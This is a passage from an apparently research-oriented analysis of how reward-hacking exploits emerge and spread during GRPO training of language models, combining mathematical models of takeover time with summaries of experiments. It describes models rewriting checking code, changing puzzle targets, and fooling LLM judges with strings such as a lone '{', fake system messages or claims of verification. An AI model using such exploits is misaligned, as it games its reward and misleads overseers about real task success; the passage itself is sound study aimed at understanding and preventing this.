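Updates from other rollouts also randomly change the exploit's probability, because all behaviors share the same weights. We can estimate the risk by treating the log-odds as a random walk whose steps have positive mean m and variance v. Let r(L) be the chance that the log-odds ever fall L below their starting value.

To fall by L₁ + L₂, the walk must first fall by L₁ and then by another L₂. If the steps are small, these two events have probabilities r(L₁) and r(L₂), so r must have the form exp(−θL). One more step cannot change the chance on average, which means that exp(−θX) must average 1 over the possible changes X. For normally distributed changes, that average is exp(−θm + θ²v/2). Setting it to 1 gives θ = 2m/v, and therefore

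P(ever falling by L) ≈ exp(−2mL/v)

Because a real walk can jump past the level L, the formula is strictly an upper bound for normally distributed steps.

Bad luck in the exploit's own rewards is very unlikely to make the exploit much rarer. Suppose f = 0.6, q0 = 0.2, B = 256 and η = 1. In a large group, each accepted exploit adds about 0.008 to the log-odds and each rejected one subtracts 0.002. Solving the averaging condition for these two changes gives a chance below one in a billion that the exploit ever loses 5% of its probability. This holds however rare the exploit is, because rarity reduces the average gain and the variance by the same proportion.

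Noise from other updates does not shrink in this way. If an exploit is always accepted and has the advantage of a lone success, its log-odds rise by an average of m = 0.0025 per step when its probability is 0.1%, and by 0.000025 when its probability is 0.001%. If unrelated updates move the log-odds by a typical 0.05 per step, v is 0.0025 at either probability. The typical move from noise is therefore 20 times the average gain at 0.1% and 2,000 times at 0.001%.

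The formula with constant m is only a first estimate, because m changes along with p. With m proportional to p, the chance satisfies (v/2)r″ + mr′ = 0, where the derivatives are with respect to the log-odds. This is the same kind of equation that Kimura solved for gene frequencies. Its solution is

P(ever falling by L) = E₁(w) / E₁(we^(−L))

where w is the starting value of 2m/v and E₁(w) is the integral of e^(−x)/x from w to infinity.

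| Starting probability | Fall to | Chance with constant m | Chance with m proportional to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | one half | 25% | 22% |
| 0.1% | one tenth | 1% | 4% |
| 0.1% | one hundredth | 0.01% | 1.5% |
| 0.001% | one half | 99% | 83% |
| 0.001% | one tenth | 95% | 59% |
| 0.001% | one hundredth | 91% | 42% |

The constant-m formula underestimates the chance of a large fall for the exploit at 0.1%, because each loss also weakens the growth that would reverse it. For the rarer exploit it overestimates the risk, because random increases strengthen growth and can raise the exploit to a level where a large fall is unlikely. An exploit that has reached 1% has about a 1 in 42,000 chance of ever falling by half. These risks depend heavily on the noise level, and the value of 0.05 used here is illustrative.

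These other updates may also be biased against rewarded outputs. *ANCORA* (2026), which uses groups of eight in a setting where only about one output in 256 is valid, argues that GRPO penalizes the few failures the policy happens to sample, and that this also lowers the probability of correct outputs that resemble them, even ones the policy never sampled. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which such losses occurred in groups made up entirely of failures. But basic GRPO makes no update when all rewards in a group are equal, so there the effect would have to come from groups with mixed results.

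An exploit could become less likely in the same way if it consists of a wrong program with an empty test function added. The policy produces wrong programs far more often than it produces this exploit, and each penalty for a wrong program may also reduce the exploit's probability. The random-walk formula does not cover this steady decrease, which would have to be represented by a lower or even negative m.

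If the noise has no direction, even a large fall in the exploit's probability is not permanent. At very low probabilities m is close to zero, and a random walk with no average movement eventually returns to any level it has left. The average time to return is infinite, though, so a training run may end before the probability recovers. Over 300 steps, noise of 0.05 per step typically moves the log-odds by about 0.87, which multiplies or divides the exploit's probability by 2.4. In that time, an exploit at 0.001% gains only 0.0075 in log-odds from its own rewards, so whether it ends the run more or less common than it began depends on chance.

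## The wait for enough rewarded exploits

Under GRPO, a step with no exploit rollouts barely changes a rare exploit's probability, so the exploit usually remains available until the policy samples it. How soon it then spreads depends on how many rewards it needs.

### The first sighting

If the exploit's probability stays at p0, the chance that T steps of B rollouts contain no exploit is

(1 − p0)^(BT)

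For small p0 this is about exp(−Bp0T), the same exponential form as the wait for a surviving mutation. On average the first exploit appears after 1/p0 rollouts, or 1/(Bp0) steps. With B = 256, this gives:

| Starting probability p0 | Mean wait (steps) | Half of runs have an exploit by step | 99% of runs have one by step | Chance of none in 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4 | 3 | 18 | almost zero |
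| 0.0001 | 39 | 27 | 180 | 0.05% |
| 0.00001 | 391 | 271 | 1,800 | 46% |

If the reward signal accepts a fraction f of exploit rollouts, the first *rewarded* exploit takes on average 1/f times as long to appear as the first exploit. With f = 1/4, the mean wait rises to 16 steps for p0 = 0.001 and 1,560 steps for p0 = 0.00001.

As with mutations, the standard deviation of these waits equals their mean. If the first rewarded exploit were enough to make hacking spread, the onset of hacking would be just as unpredictable.

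### Exploits planted at known rates

Lyu and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of how exploits start. They planted exploits in their policy by replacing some of 2,000 of its own correct answers with fixed strings from 14 families of exploit, then fine-tuning it on the result. Five families each made up 0.3% of the examples, another five 1.2% each, and the remaining four 4.0% each. The researchers rotated these doses across three versions of the data, so that every exploit appeared at every dose. A given judge accepts a string equally often whatever its dose, so the design can separate the effect of the starting probability p0 from that of the acceptance rate f.

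Before training, they estimated p0 from 4,000 responses for each starting policy and set of problems. To measure f, they submitted each string to each judge as the answer to 471 problems. They then did 36 main runs. Twenty-four combined four judges with three starting policies and with hard or easy problems. Nine tested three more judges on hard problems, and three used policies without planted exploits.

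An exploit spread in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first to spread was the one with the highest exposure, meaning the expected number of rewarded exploit rollouts per step at the start. It had the highest acceptance rate in only six of those runs and the highest starting probability in only two, and in five it had neither.

The judge's overall accuracy did not help predict exploitation. The judge R1-Distill-Verifier had a balanced accuracy of 97.9% on the policy's answers, compared with 93.3% for the original model it was fine-tuned from. But it accepted a lone "{" as a correct answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model. On hard problems, exploits spread in all three runs with R1-Distill-Verifier as the judge and in one of three with the original model.

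The 12 runs share three starting policies, so they are less independent than they look. They also don't establish that exposure is exactly the right formula. Lyu and colleagues report that the winner still comes first in every run if p0 counts anywhere from about half as much as f to about 1.7 times as much.

Six more runs tested exposure more strictly. Each starting policy had only two planted exploits, which together made up 3 to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. The researchers chose the pairs so that either p0 or f alone would predict the wrong winner, and they recorded their predictions before training. In one pair, about 2% of the policy's responses posed as a system message and about 1.5% explained why the answer was correct. The judge accepted the explanations on 90% of problems and the fake system messages on 30%, and the explanations won both runs.

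Four more runs repeated earlier ones with one exploit blocked by a rule. This table counts the runs in which each measure identified the first exploit to spread:

| Measure | 12 main runs | 6 runs with two planted exploits | 4 runs with one exploit blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Acceptance rate alone | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Starting probability alone | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The researchers chose the runs in the last two columns partly because the measures disagreed on them, so these columns exaggerate how badly acceptance rate alone would perform in ordinary training.

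### Several hundred rewards before onset

In the main runs, exploits with higher exposure also spread sooner. For the 12 winners, the onset step fell in proportion to exposure raised to the power of 1.03. The fitted line is

ln t = 5.64 − 1.03 ln x

where t is the onset step and x is the exposure. An exploit that earns two rewards per step at the start should reach onset around step 140, and one that earns four around step 70. This is what we would expect if an exploit needs a roughly fixed number of rewards before it spreads.

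The winning exploits and the two that spread later in these runs had each collected 234 to 804 rewards before onset. In a separate check, the researchers trained the policy against a judge that accepted any answer outside the usual answer box. The policy began exploiting this judge at step 150, after about 300 rewards.

The number of rewarded exploits needed before onset ranged from 234 to 804, which is wide for a number that is supposed to be fixed. The timing formula is also only moderately accurate. In the runs with two planted exploits, onset came at 62 to 73% of the predicted step, because the winners' reward rates rose faster than in the main runs. These winners needed 378 to 670 rewards, which is within the earlier range. In the later runs, all nine onsets of correctly predicted winners fell inside the 90% windows the researchers had recorded in advance, but the windows were wide,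 with one running from step 44 to step 153.

The length of the run therefore helps determine which exploits appear harmless. Every exploit that spread in the main runs had an exposure of at least 1.92. At that rate an exploit earns 576 rewards in 300 steps, so the runs may have ended before exploits with much lower exposure could spread. For the untrained policy, whose exposure was below 0.03, the formula predicts onset after step 10,000. That is far outside the range of the data, and the policy would probably change in other ways long before then.

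### How much the first reward matters

If an exploit must collect hundreds of rewards before onset, the timing of the first one has little effect on the total wait. Suppose that onset requires k rewards, which arrive independently at a constant rate x. The wait then has mean k/x and standard deviation √k/x, so its relative spread is 1/√k. The standard deviation equals the mean when k = 1 but is only 5% of the mean when k = 400. In reality, each reward also makes the next one slightly more likely, so early luck matters somewhat more than this calculation suggests.

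We can use a run with two planted exploits to roughly estimate how much one reward raises an exploit's log-odds. The winning exploit started at 2.1% of responses, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. Onset requires the share of accepted exploits to rise by five percentage points, so the exploit had to reach about 10% of responses, a gain of 1.7 in log-odds. Dividing that gain by the 378 to 670 rewards that winners needed in these runs gives 0.0025 to 0.0044 per reward, net of the penalties for rejected attempts. The researchers tested the policy only every ten steps, so the exploit may have been well past the threshold when they measured it, and the true gain may be larger.

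A single reward therefore raised the exploit's odds by roughly half a percent or less. At the starting rate of 3.3 rewards per step, removing the first reward would have delayed onset by about a third of a step.

The first reward accounts for even less of the wait in the example with p0 = 0.001. If the judge accepts every exploit, the first reward arrives after about four steps, but onset on the fitted line is near step 1,100, so nearly all of the wait is spent collecting further rewards.

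These counts come from runs with 256 rollouts per step and a single learning rate. In the idealized policy, doubling the rollouts would double the number of rewards needed but not change the number of steps. But Deng and colleagues saw earlier onsets with more rollouts per prompt, which they attribute to earlier discovery of rare hacks. A lone success also gets a larger advantage in a larger group (7.9 in a group of 64, compared with 3.75 in a group of 16), which may contribute to the earlier onsets.

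### Why some well-supplied exploits stayed rare

Lyu and colleagues sorted the problems by how often the untrained policy solved them in eight attempts, counting one or two successes as hard and five to seven as easy. They then compared twelve pairs of runs with the same judge and starting policy, where one run used hard problems and the other used easy ones. An exploit spread only on the hard problems in seven pairs, and only on the easy problems in none.

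Early in training, the judges accepted 14.7% of exploit responses in both problem sets, but an accepted exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems.

However, the size of the reward cannot fully explain the difference. On easy problems, some exploits with an exposure as high as 9.4 never spread. At that rate, an exploit would collect about 2,800 rewards in 300 steps. Even if each counted for only 1/2.6 as much as a reward on a hard problem, the total would equal about 1,080 hard-problem rewards, more than any exploit that spread had needed. Penalties for rejected attempts, which are much larger on easy problems, account for much of the difference.

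GRPO's division by the standard deviation explains only part of the gap in advantage between hard and easy problems. Lyu and colleagues calculate that without this division, an accepted response would still have an advantage of about 0.8 on hard problems and 0.33 to 0.39 on easy ones.

On hard problems, competition kept most of the remaining high-exposure exploits rare. In the main runs, ten exploits with an exposure above 1.92 failed to spread, and nine of them lost to an exploit with higher exposure in the same run. The tenth had an exposure of 2.74, and no exploit spread in its run.

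### Competition and later takeovers

Blocking an exploit did not protect the judge for long. In two of the four blocking runs, the researchers blocked the exploit that the judge accepted most often, and the exploit that had won before won again. In the other two, they blocked the previous winner, and a different exploit took its place with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. The 14 planted exploits provided more replacements than a natural policy might have, but a developer who fixes only the loophole that a policy is currently using may still gain very little time.

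In six runs, a second exploit spread later and overtook the first. In every case, the judge accepted the second exploit more often. Between the two onsets, it accepted 68 to 100% of the later exploit's responses and 39 to 93% of the earlier one's. This resembles clonal interference, where a fitter line overtakes one that is already spreading.

Exposure cannot predict these takeovers because it describes conditions at the start. Once the first exploit dominates, another exploit can become more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the first and the policy still samples it.

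Chance can matter more under that last condition. In two runs with the same pair of exploits and the same judge, one exploit claimed that "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer, and the other explained why the answer was correct. The claim spread first in both runs, although the judge accepted it less often than the explanation. In one run, explanations started at 0.39% of responses and spread 20 steps after the claim. In the other, they started at 0.59% but disappeared from the policy's outputs, and the claim remained dominant. Two runs are too few to prove that luck made the difference, but the disappearance is the closest parallel in these experiments to a beneficial mutation that dies out while it is rare.

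### How far the planted exploits can be generalized

Lyu and colleagues trained a single policy with 1.5 billion parameters on math problems with whole-number answers. They could detect only the 14 known families of exploit, and larger policies may find others. In the main runs, planted strings replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than would normally slip into such data. The runs with two planted exploits are more realistic in this respect, but they cover only three pairs of exploits and two judges.

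The researchers also note that planting does not reproduce how exploits arise naturally. The planted strings are short, fixed and easy to distinguish from honest answers, whereas a natural exploit usually shares most of its text with honest work.

The direct evidence that planting caused the exploitation is limited. An exploit spread in all three runs with planted examples and in none of the three matching runs without them. Across the 24 core runs, exploits spread more often at higher doses, but the trend narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

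### Cheating examples that nobody planted

The Countdown-Code experiments of Khalifa and colleagues show how an exploit's starting probability can rise by accident. Their fine-tuning examples came from o4-mini, an OpenAI model that sometimes rewrote the checking code when it failed to solve a puzzle. The researchers followed the common practice of keeping every example that passed the check, so successful cheats made up about 1.2% of the data.

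In reinforcement learning, the models that hacked adopted the exploit within 100 steps. When the researchers removed the cheating examples from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's fine-tuning data and repeated the training, hacking stayed near zero. The model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than under any other countermeasure they tried. This is strong evidence that the few cheating examples were responsible for the hacking.

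The timing is roughly consistent with the results for planted exploits. If the batch size of 32 refers to prompts, each step had 256 rollouts. A model that cheated in 1.2% of them would be rewarded for cheating about three times per step, and at that rate the line fitted by Lyu and colleagues predicts onset near step 90. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the learning rate was three times as high and the models' true starting rates may have been well below 1.2%.

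A second experiment varied the share of cheating examples while keeping the total number of examples at 2,000. In all three small models, hacking began later with 5% cheating examples than with 10 or 20%. In Llama-3.2-3B, the hacking rate eventually reached about 80% at every share, so the share affected only the timing. In Qwen2.5-3B, it also affected the final rate, which was about 19% with 5% cheating examples and 45 to 52% with 10 or 20%. A wait for enough rewarded exploits would explain the delay but not the lower final rate in Qwen2.5-3B.

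The share of cheating examples seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B hacked less than 20% of the time after fine-tuning on the full set, which contained nearly 190 cheats among 15,600 examples. It hacked 80% of the time after fine-tuning on the smaller set, which contained 100 cheats among 2,000 examples, although the total amount of fine-tuning also differed. Some models, such as Llama-3.1-8B, hardly ever hacked even after fine-tuning on the contaminated data.

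Fine-tuning also affected which exploit the models used. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the check, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, instead changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. Both exploits pass the check, so it makes sense that a model would use the more familiar one. But the two models also differ in size, which could contribute to the difference.

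### Estimating a probability too small to count

Measuring exposure before training requires an estimate of p0. Lyu and colleagues could get one by counting, because any exploit common enough to spread in their main runs would appear about 30 times in 4,000 samples. If an exploit doesn't appear in n samples, its probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 4,000 samples, that limit is 0.00075, so the exposure is at most 0.19.

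Counting becomes impractical for rarer exploits, which may still matter in longer runs. Showing that p0 is below 0.00001 would take about 300,000 samples without an exploit, four times the number of rollouts in the whole 300-step run. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) say in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that reliably estimating such a probability takes about a million samples.

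One alternative is importance sampling, which *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) applies to rare outputs. The researcher samples from a different distribution in which the rare event is common, and then weights each result to correct for this. For responses that begin with an opening y, the estimate from m samples is

p̂ = (1/m) · Σ E_i · p(y_i)/q(y_i)

where E_i is 1 if response i contains the exploit and 0 otherwise, p(y_i) is the probability that the model would write that opening by itself, and q(y_i) is the probability that the researcher's method supplies it. Suppose the model writes a certain opening once in 100,000 responses, and 40% of the responses that begin this way exploit. If the researcher supplies the opening half the time, 20% of the samples contain an exploit and each gets a weight of 0.00002. The estimate is then 0.000004, which is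 correct if exploits never follow any other opening.

EleutherAI tested this approach on GPT-OSS-20b, using coding problems with deliberately flawed checkers. The researchers trained a copy of the model to write exploits without reasoning text, then had the copy produce reasoning and exploits together. They gave the first few words of this reasoning to the original model and let it finish. To check the estimates, they also sampled the original model without these opening words at several points in its training.

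| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.003 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 |

The early estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude, and some later ones exceeded 1, which is impossible for a probability. Underestimates are more dangerous in a safety test. At checkpoint 1, the estimate implies 0.0002 exploits in a run of 76,800 rollouts, while the measured rate implies about 22. That measured rate is uncertain because it is based on two exploits in about 10,000 attempts.

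The method failed because it used openings about deliberate cheating, whereas most early exploits seemed accidental. The model often began by writing ordinary code that happened to fool the checker. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the exploits followed reasoning that contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass". By checkpoint 44, this share had fallen to 16.7%.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. Using only the first few checkpoints, it correctly separated the exploit types that would later exceed a 10% rate from those that would not in all 16 cases. But only two of the ten negative cases came from the model trained on exploits. The other eight came from models trained on unrelated data, and these are much easier to distinguish from the positive cases. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a related warning sign, a score from directly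 probing the model about possible hacks, which rose about 40 steps before the hacking rate did.

EleutherAI also trained its model by supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, partly because this allowed more experiments and gave a more predictable learning curve. Fine-tuning supplies exploits whether or not the model would have produced them, so the model does not have to find a first exploit or earn rewards for it. The experiment can therefore test ways of estimating an exploit's probability when it is small, but not how long the exploit takes to spread.

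*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, but for a single output token rather than a whole program. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from probabilities measured on a limited set of prompts to what would happen with many more. It assumes the measured prompts are representative of the rest, which may be reasonable when a developer already has the full set of training problems.

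In Liu and colleagues' method, the model writes all the text itself instead of starting from openings supplied by another source, so it can still find an exploit by accident. The model writes many responses in parallel and stops at intervals. At each stop, the algorithm groups the unfinished responses by how they might develop, copies some from groups with few members and drops some from crowded groups. It also adjusts the remaining responses' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is correct on average however the groups are chosen.

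In one test, Liu and colleagues estimated how often a small model would turn a children's story toxic. About a million ordinary samples gave a probability of 0.0000124. Averaged over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, the best versions of the new method came within 5% of this. However, individual runs varied by more than the probability itself, and the method was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. They did not test it on reward hacking, where it may be hard to tell from a half-written program whether the finished one will exploit the reward.

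## How takeover time depends on the exploit's starting probability

An exploit's takeover time is the number of steps it takes to go from its starting probability p0 to one half. If two exploits earn the same rewards but one starts out ten times rarer, the rarer one can take three times or ten times as long under GRPO, depending on what else earns a reward. The same difference would delay a gene variant only a little, because a variant reaches half the population in about (1/s) ln N generations.

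The equations below describe average growth and leave out luck. Those without a citation are derived here.

### An equation for wrong answers, applied to exploits

Rad and colleagues begin with a policy that gives either a good or a bad answer and has a single logit to adjust. Let p be the probability of a bad answer. The gradient with respect to the logit is 1 − p when the policy samples a bad answer and −p when it samples a good one. Multiplying each by its advantage and its probability gives the average update:

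p · A_bad · (1 − p) + (1 − p) · A_good · (−p) = p(1 − p)(A_bad − A_good)

This is the change in log-odds. A small change in log-odds changes the probability by p(1 − p) times as much, so the factor appears twice:

dp/dt = η · [p(1 − p)]² · (A_bad − A_good)

For rewards of 0 and 1, the difference in average advantage equals the difference in acceptance rates divided by the standard deviation of the rewards.

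The same algebra works for an exploit and everything else the policy produces. Let p now be the exploit's probability, f its acceptance rate and b the acceptance rate of all other rollouts. Then

dp/dt = η · (f − b)/√(q(1 − q)) · [p(1 − p)]²

where q = b + (f − b)p is the share of all rollouts that earn a reward. This assumes large groups, a single exploit and other output that is spread over many behaviors.

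If only the exploit earns a reward and the checker always accepts it, then b = 0, f = 1 and q = p. The standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which cancels part of the squared factor and leaves

dp/dt = c · [p(1 − p)]^1.5

Here and below, c is a rate constant. In this case, a rarer exploit stands out more in its group, which helps it spread.

If honest answers also earn rewards at a steady rate, the standard deviation hardly depends on the exploit while the exploit is rare. The squared factor then remains:

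dp/dt = c · [p(1 − p)]²

The same equation holds when the trainer subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, whatever else earns a reward.

A constant s, as in biology, requires a different kind of update. In an appendix, Barzdukas and colleagues show that the natural gradient provides one. It corrects for how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to each logit, so a behavior's logit rises at a rate that depends only on its reward, however rare the behavior is. The result is the replicator equation:

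dp/dt = s · p(1 − p)

They describe ordinary gradient training as a "warped" version of this equation.

### Three takeover times

With constant s, the log-odds rise in a straight line and

T = (1/s) · ln((1 − p0)/p0)

For the 1.5-power law, Rad and colleagues give an exact solution for the decline of wrong answers. It uses the quantity φ(p) = (2p − 1)/√(p(1 − p)), which changes at a constant rate. For a growing exploit, φ rises by c/2 per step and reaches zero when p is one half, so

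T = (2/c) · (1 − 2p0)/√(p0(1 − p0))

which is about 2/(c√p0) for small p0.

For the square law, we integrate 1/[p(1 − p)]² from p0 to one half. Since 1/(p(1 − p)) equals 1/p + 1/(1 − p), squaring it and integrating each term gives

T = (1/c) · [1/p0 − 1/(1 − p0) + 2 ln((1 − p0)/p0)]

which is about 1/(c·p0) for small p0.

The table gives these times in units of 1/s or 1/c, where s and c are the rate constants. The three laws have different constants, so the table shows how each time grows as the exploit's starting probability falls, but not which law is fastest in a given run.

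| Starting probability p0 | Constant s | 1.5-power law | Square law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 13.3 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 19.7 | 108 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 63 | 1,010 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 200 | 10,000 |
| 0.00001 | 11.5 | 632 | 100,000 |

With constant s, making a rare exploit ten times rarer at the start adds 2.3 units to the takeover time. The same change multiplies the takeover time by about 3.2 under the 1.5-power law and by about 10 under the square law.

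The laws also differ in how much of the takeover time passes while the exploit is still rare. An exploit that starts at 0.01% spends a quarter of its takeover time reaching 0.1% if s is constant, 68% under the 1.5-power law, and 90% under the square law. Under the square law, the final rise from 10% to 50% takes about 0.13% of the total.

Estimating an exploit's past from its recent growth is therefore risky. Suppose an exploit obeys the square law and has just reached 10%. Its log-odds are rising by 0.09c per step, and a logistic curve fitted at that point would imply that it took 78 units to grow from 0.01%, when it actually took about 10,000.

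### Small groups slow down a rare exploit

The 1.5-power law assumes large groups. When the exploit is the only source of reward, the large-group formula gives an accepted rollout an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), which is about 100 at p = 0.0001. But in a group of eight, no advantage can exceed 2.47.

Once p falls well below 1/G, where G is the group size, almost every exploit rollout is the only one in its group, so its advantage stops growing as the exploit becomes rarer. For groups of eight, the exploit's log-odds then rise by about 2.47ηp per step, so its growth again follows the square law.

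Averaging over all possible numbers of exploits in a group of eight rollouts gives takeover times of about 47, 410 and 4,050 units of 1/η for starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The 1.5-power law gives 20, 63 and 200 for the same probabilities. At 0.0001, the power law would be accurate only with groups of roughly 10,000 rollouts.

Small groups also reduce how much honest success slows the exploit's spread. In large groups, an always-accepted exploit that starts at a probability of 0.001 takes about eight times as long to spread when 20% of other rollouts succeed as when none do. In groups of eight, it takes about one and a half times as long.

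### When the logarithmic formula applies

Even with p0 in place of 1/N, the biological formula describes an exploit's spread only if training raises the exploit's log-odds at a constant rate. Natural gradients, the direct policy update of Rad and colleagues, and repeated retraining on reward-weighted samples all do this, but ordinary GRPO doesn't when the exploit is rare.

The formula is a reasonable approximation for an exploit that is already common. Between 30% and 70%, p(1 − p) only varies from 0.21 to 0.25, so the log-odds rise almost steadily under the square law too. However, a value of s measured in that range doesn't apply to an exploit at 0.01%. An exploit starting at 0.01% would take twice as long to take over as one starting at 1% if s were constant, but 93 times as long under the square law.

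Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui (2026) point out the same difference in *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL*, a study of diffusion language models, which write by gradually filling in masked text. They use the replicator equation because it has a simple exponential solution, but note that ordinary gradient ascent on logits follows a cubic equation that has no such solution. They argue that their conclusion still holds because both equations concentrate probability on the highest-scoring options. This is reasonable for where training ends up, but the two equations can give enormously different times to get there.

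### A penalty for leaving the starting policy

Many trainers add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference policy, often the one it started from. Rad and colleagues represent it as a pull on the log-odds, proportional to how far they have moved. For a rare exploit under the square law, the log-odds L then change by

dL/dt = c·p − β(L − L0)

where L0 is the starting value and β the strength of the pull. If x is the gain L − L0, then p is about p0·e^x, and the exploit keeps growing only if c·p0·e^x stays above βx. The hardest point to pass is x = 1, so the exploit takes over only if

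c·p0 > β/e

With c = 1 and β = 0.01, this threshold is about 0.37%. An exploit that starts at 0.5% takes over, while the probability of one that starts at 0.01% grows by about 1% of its initial value and then stops. The second exploit's takeover time is infinite unless chance pushes its probability past the threshold.

With c = 1, β = 0.01 and p0 = 0.0001, reward and penalty balance at three points, although Rad and colleagues state that they always balance at exactly one. The lowest of the three is stable and keeps the exploit near its starting probability. Their proof relies on the penalty's pull growing steadily with the log-odds, but the push from the reward also grows until p reaches one half.

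This barrier depends on how the trainer applies the penalty. The equation uses the natural gradient for the penalty but the ordinary gradient for the reward. If both use the ordinary gradient, the penalty's pull on a rare exploit is also proportional to p, and growth stops only once the log-odds have risen by A/λ, where A is the exploit's advantage and λ is the penalty's weight. With A = 2 and λ = 0.01, the log-odds could rise by 200, far more than any exploit needs to take over.

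### Tests of the original equation

In experiments with random checker errors, Rad and colleagues tested the direction and speed of training under different levels of noise, but not takeover times. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps, with groups of eight and no KL penalty, and measured accuracy on 594 problems outside the training set.

Wrong answers took over in a setting where they made up about 87% of the total at the start, so that result is weak evidence about a behavior that starts at 0.1%. The random errors also rewarded wrong programs of every kind instead of one recognizable exploit.

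Two of their settings do bear on the standard deviation in the equation, which separates the 1.5-power law from the square law. In both, the checker accepted correct programs 30 percentage points more often than wrong ones. One checker rejected 70% of correct programs and every wrong one, and accuracy rose by 3.2 points. The other accepted every correct program and 70% of wrong ones, and accuracy rose by 1.8 points. The first checker gave far fewer rewards, so each reward carried a larger advantage. Under the large-group equation, with 87% wrong answers, training should start out 2.3 times as fast with the first checker.

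The researchers connect this difference to their formulas for the end of training, but those formulas imply that the second checker should have done better, and it did worse. The early advantage of rare rewards is a better explanation.

### Words planted in forest stories

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) varied the starting probability more directly. The company trained Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct to write a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. Each word had its own 100-step run, with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. Using a word is an artificial exploit, but the researchers can tell for certain whether a story contains it.

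"Whisper" was already in 84% of stories before training began. The other five words took between 11 and more than 100 steps to reach 50%. "Tuesday" was at 47.7% when its run ended at step 100.

The table compares these times with the predictions of the three laws. Each law uses one rate constant for all five words, chosen to minimize its proportional errors, with "Tuesday" counted as 100 steps.

| Word | Starting rate | Observed steps to 50% | Constant s | 1.5-power law | Square law |
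|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 30 | 23 | 17 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 39 | 44 | 52 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 41 | 53 | 77 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 | 46 | 76 | 152 |

The 1.5-power law fits best, with worst errors of about 30%. The constant-s model is off by a factor of more than two for "Tuesday", and the square law is off by a factor of almost three for "forgotten". Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the data gives a takeover time proportional to p0 to the power −0.55, close to the −0.5 predicted by the 1.5-power law.

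We would expect this law if only the word affected the reward, the trainer divided by the standard deviation, and the groups were large. If all 128 rollouts answered the same prompt as a single group, correcting for that group size changes the predictions to 8, 21, 43, 57 and 96 steps, which brings "Tuesday" close to the observed time. With groups of eight, "Tuesday" should have taken about 32 times as long as "forgotten", but the observed ratio was a little over nine.

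In Lyu and colleagues' experiment with planted exploits, by contrast, the slope against exposure was −1.03. Their judges also rewarded ordinary answers, and the square law applies under that condition and predicts a slope of −1. Each experiment therefore has about the slope we would expect from its reward system, although the experiments also differed in learning rate, model and task.

### How much the rarest words can show

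The starting rates of the rare words are very uncertain. All six printed rates match multiples of 1/640 after rounding, so the researchers may have sampled 640 stories, or five batches of 128. If so, "Tuesday" appeared in one story, "copper" in two and "ocean" in three.

At 95% confidence, one sighting in 640 stories is compatible with a true rate from 0.004% to 0.87%, and three sightings with a rate from 0.1% to 1.4%. We therefore can't conclude from these counts that "Tuesday" was rarer than "ocean", let alone three times rarer.

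Sampling error alone can't reconcile the other two laws with the data, though, if all five words share a rate constant. For the square law to explain the times for "forgotten" and "midnight", "midnight" would need a starting rate of about 4.5%, which would have produced 29 sightings instead of ten. If s is constant and matched to those two words, "ocean" would need a starting rate of about 0.0045%, which would make three sightings extremely unlikely. But the words may have had different rate constants, and then the comparison can't identify the law.

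Prime Intellect describes the relationship as log-linear above a starting rate of about 1%, which matches constant s, since each halving of the rate between "forgotten" and "midnight" added about three steps. Its description of the relationship as flatter below 1% is misleading, because each halving added about 15 steps between "midnight" and "ocean" and more than 55 between "copper" and "Tuesday". The times are nearly flat only between "ocean" and "copper", whose rates could not be distinguished in the sample. Rare words took longer than the log-linear pattern predicts, which supports the company's broader point that rare hacks are "just slow".

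### The same word under different rewards

In other runs, Prime Intellect kept the same hidden word, "silver", but changed the official task. The model wrote a short text about exercise that had to satisfy up to nine checks, such as using no commas and having exactly five sentences. The reward was a weighted average of the score on these checks and a hidden bonus for "silver".

| Official reward | What happened to the official score | Steps to 50% "silver" |
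|---|---|---|
| Pass every check | Stayed near zero | 38 |
| Only the easiest check | Perfect from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one check | Perfect from the start | 51 |
| Average of all nine checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The exploit took twice as long to take over in the slowest run as in the fastest, about the difference that a fourfold change in p0 would produce under the 1.5-power law. The company attributes this difference to competition between gradients, in which the hidden reward has more influence when the official reward can't improve.

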